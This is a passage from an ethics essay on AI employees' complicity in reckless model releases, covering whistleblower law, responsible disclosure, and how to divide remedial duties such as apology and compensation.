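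New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but has no whistleblower section. Employees, former employees and contractors in New York can rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects them if they tell a supervisor or a public body about something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

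In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The Directive covers contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. It also protects some public disclosures, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or when the discloser reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent. In this respect it comes closer than SB 53 to what the letter's signatories wanted. But Article 87 is about breaches of the Act, so it offers less protection to someone who thinks a legal release is reckless.

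The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of the gaps in the United States. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no law prohibits what they report. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

None of these laws requires an employee to speak because of her complicity. They make speaking less risky, which matters more on De George's theory, since an employee who is safe from retaliation can less easily argue that the risk is unreasonable.

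### Telling without arming anyone

A disclosure can itself cause a disaster. The engineer could publish the answers the model gave when she asked it about growing a pathogen. That would prove her point, but it might also help somebody grow the pathogen. She could show that the company is rushing by releasing her faster training method, but then every rival could use it.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar thinks people who leak state secrets seldom know enough to foresee the consequences. They may not know why officials kept something secret, and revealing it can endanger lives. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, reply that everyone who chooses under uncertainty has incomplete information, so Sagar's standard would rule out all disclosure. They ask instead that the discloser reveal nothing she knows to be false, have adequate evidence for what she does reveal, and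 be as informative as possible for a given audience. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, also allows people to disclose some state secrets if they suitably constrain the disclosure and it reveals something the public ought to know.

The engineer can satisfy most of these demands by disclosing different information to different people. The public needs to know that the company never ran the test. An official who can order the company to run it may need the model's answers as well. Nobody outside the company needs the training method, which has nothing to do with whether the announcement was true.

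Security flaws are harder to disclose, because if the engineer announces that outsiders could steal the model, she invites them to try. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a deadline, such as 90 days. The deadline gives the manufacturer a reason to fix the flaw quickly, and customers can then install the repair. But nobody can recall a stolen model, so a regulator with the power to inspect the company is probably a better audience than the public, even after the deadline.

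Sagar also thinks leakers should identify themselves so that the public can examine their motives. His argument has some force in an industry where an employee may own shares in a rival. But Kumar and Santoro prefer an anonymous disclosure to silence when it serves the public interest and the evidence is good. That seems right about the missing test, because whether the company has the results doesn't depend on what the engineer hopes to gain.

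### What Ruth owes the survivors

Telling the truth about a wrong can begin to put it right. People who took part may also have to apologise, pay compensation, give up what they gained or work to undo the damage. These are remedial duties, meaning duties a person has because she took part in a wrong.

Suppose Ruth joined the 50 people pushing the boulder, when 40 would have been enough, and it destroyed the town. If compensation meant making up only for the loss she personally caused, she would owe the survivors nothing, because they would have been no better off if she had picked apples instead. But the other 50 could say the same, and the survivors would then bear the whole loss. Somebody has to bear it, and those who pushed the boulder for money have a much weaker claim to be spared than the survivors, who were asleep in their houses.

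The sceptic told Ruth that refusing was pointless because it would have saved nobody. That argument doesn't apply here, because her money can rebuild part of a house.

A rich stranger could also pay to rebuild it, so we still need a reason to ask Ruth first. Kutz can cite her participation as that reason, and a causal theorist can cite her push. They may disagree about the airman whose bomb doors jammed, because on a purely causal view he may not have contributed to anything that needs repairing. Even so, it would be odd for him to meet a survivor and not mention that he was there.

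Ruth shouldn't keep her pay, even if other people have already paid for the rebuilding, because she earned it by taking part in a massacre. How much she should give up depends on what she gained, not on how much harm she did. Throwing the money off the cliff would deprive her of the profit, but giving it to the survivors would also help them.

An apology works differently because people can't split one between them. Even if 50 people have apologised to a survivor, Ruth still owes a full apology of her own. She would need to say what she did, not just that she is sorry a boulder fell. She would also need to have stopped doing it. An engineer who apologises for a reckless release and starts work on the next one a day later has told people very little about what she regrets.

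The friend whose picnic ruined the flower bed wasn't at fault, so it would be misleading for her to apologize in a way that admitted wrongdoing. She could still offer to help replace the flowers.

### Dividing the bill

Suppose the victim's family in the assassination case loses $1.4 million. The villain and the hitman should pay first, but neither can, which leaves the 140 donors. If each donor owed only for the difference she made, the family would get nothing. If the donors share the loss equally, each owes $10,000.

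Suppose that 40 of the donors have disappeared. If the remaining 100 pay only their own shares, the family loses $400,000. If they also cover the missing shares, each pays $14,000. That is a lot to ask of people who gave only $100 each, but making the family bear the loss is harder to justify. The legal rule of joint and several liability addresses this problem by letting a victim recover the whole loss from any wrongdoer, who can then ask the others to contribute.

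Courts have sometimes divided liability even when nobody could tell who caused which injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued the makers of a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but couldn't identify which company had made the pills in each case. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each company according to its share of the market, unless the company proved it hadn't made the pills in question.

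Equal shares look unfair when some people did much more than others. We could instead give each person a weight for her contribution and divide by the total:

share = the person's weight ÷ the sum of everyone's weights

If the lead researcher, the engineer and the recruiter have weights of 6, 3 and 1 and together owe $1 million, they pay $600,000, $300,000 and $100,000. Lepora and Goodin's centrality is more useful for dividing a bill than it was for assigning blame. The four armourers' scores were tiny, but because they were equal, each armourer would owe a quarter. The method fails only if everyone's score is zero.

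In practice, an AI company should usually pay before its staff do, because it has more money and its executives made the decisions. What its employees owe matters more if the company goes bankrupt, or if the victims want something other than money, such as an honest account from the people who built the model.

### Repair in advance

People who wrongly expose others to a risk owe them something even before any harm occurs. They can't compensate the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but they can tell the people exposed about the risk, admit their own part in it and stop adding to it. They can also make the harm less likely, which is impossible after an ordinary injury.

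If the catastrophe could kill everyone, there may be no one left to compensate afterwards, so any repair has to come first. Cash payments would be useless even then. If an employee sold $1.5 million of shares and divided the money among eight billion people, each would get about a fiftieth of a cent. She would do more for them by spending the money on reducing the risk, perhaps by funding independent tests.

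It is hard to say how much a participant should do. We might ask her to remove as much risk as she added, but if someone else would have done her job, she may have added none. Dividing the whole risk among the participants avoids this problem, but the shares can be very large. Suppose a company imposes a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people, which is 80 million deaths in expectation, and its 2,000 employees share responsibility equally. Each employee's share is 40,000 expected deaths, which nobody could make up for by donating her salary.

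She might come closer to repair by changing what the company does. If a lead researcher persuades it to take precautions that cut the chance from 1 to 0.9 per cent, eight million fewer people die in expectation. So repair can sometimes be a reason for a participant to stay in a job she would otherwise have to leave. But it is a dangerous reason to rely on, because an employee who wants to stay can always tell herself that she is about to make the company safer.

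Planning to make amends also doesn't make her act permissible. If she plans to speed up a reckless release and then donate enough to cancel the added risk, the people she endangers still haven't agreed to that risk, and the donation may not cancel it. The duty to repair arises because she has acted wrongly.

Joseph Rotblat's campaign against nuclear weapons is a better model. He worked against the danger he had helped to create, and he didn't need to show that the bomb would have failed without him. A safety researcher who wants to make amends for her earlier work can do the same, but she must consider what her new work achieves. If it mainly helps her company release dangerous models sooner, it adds to what she owes.
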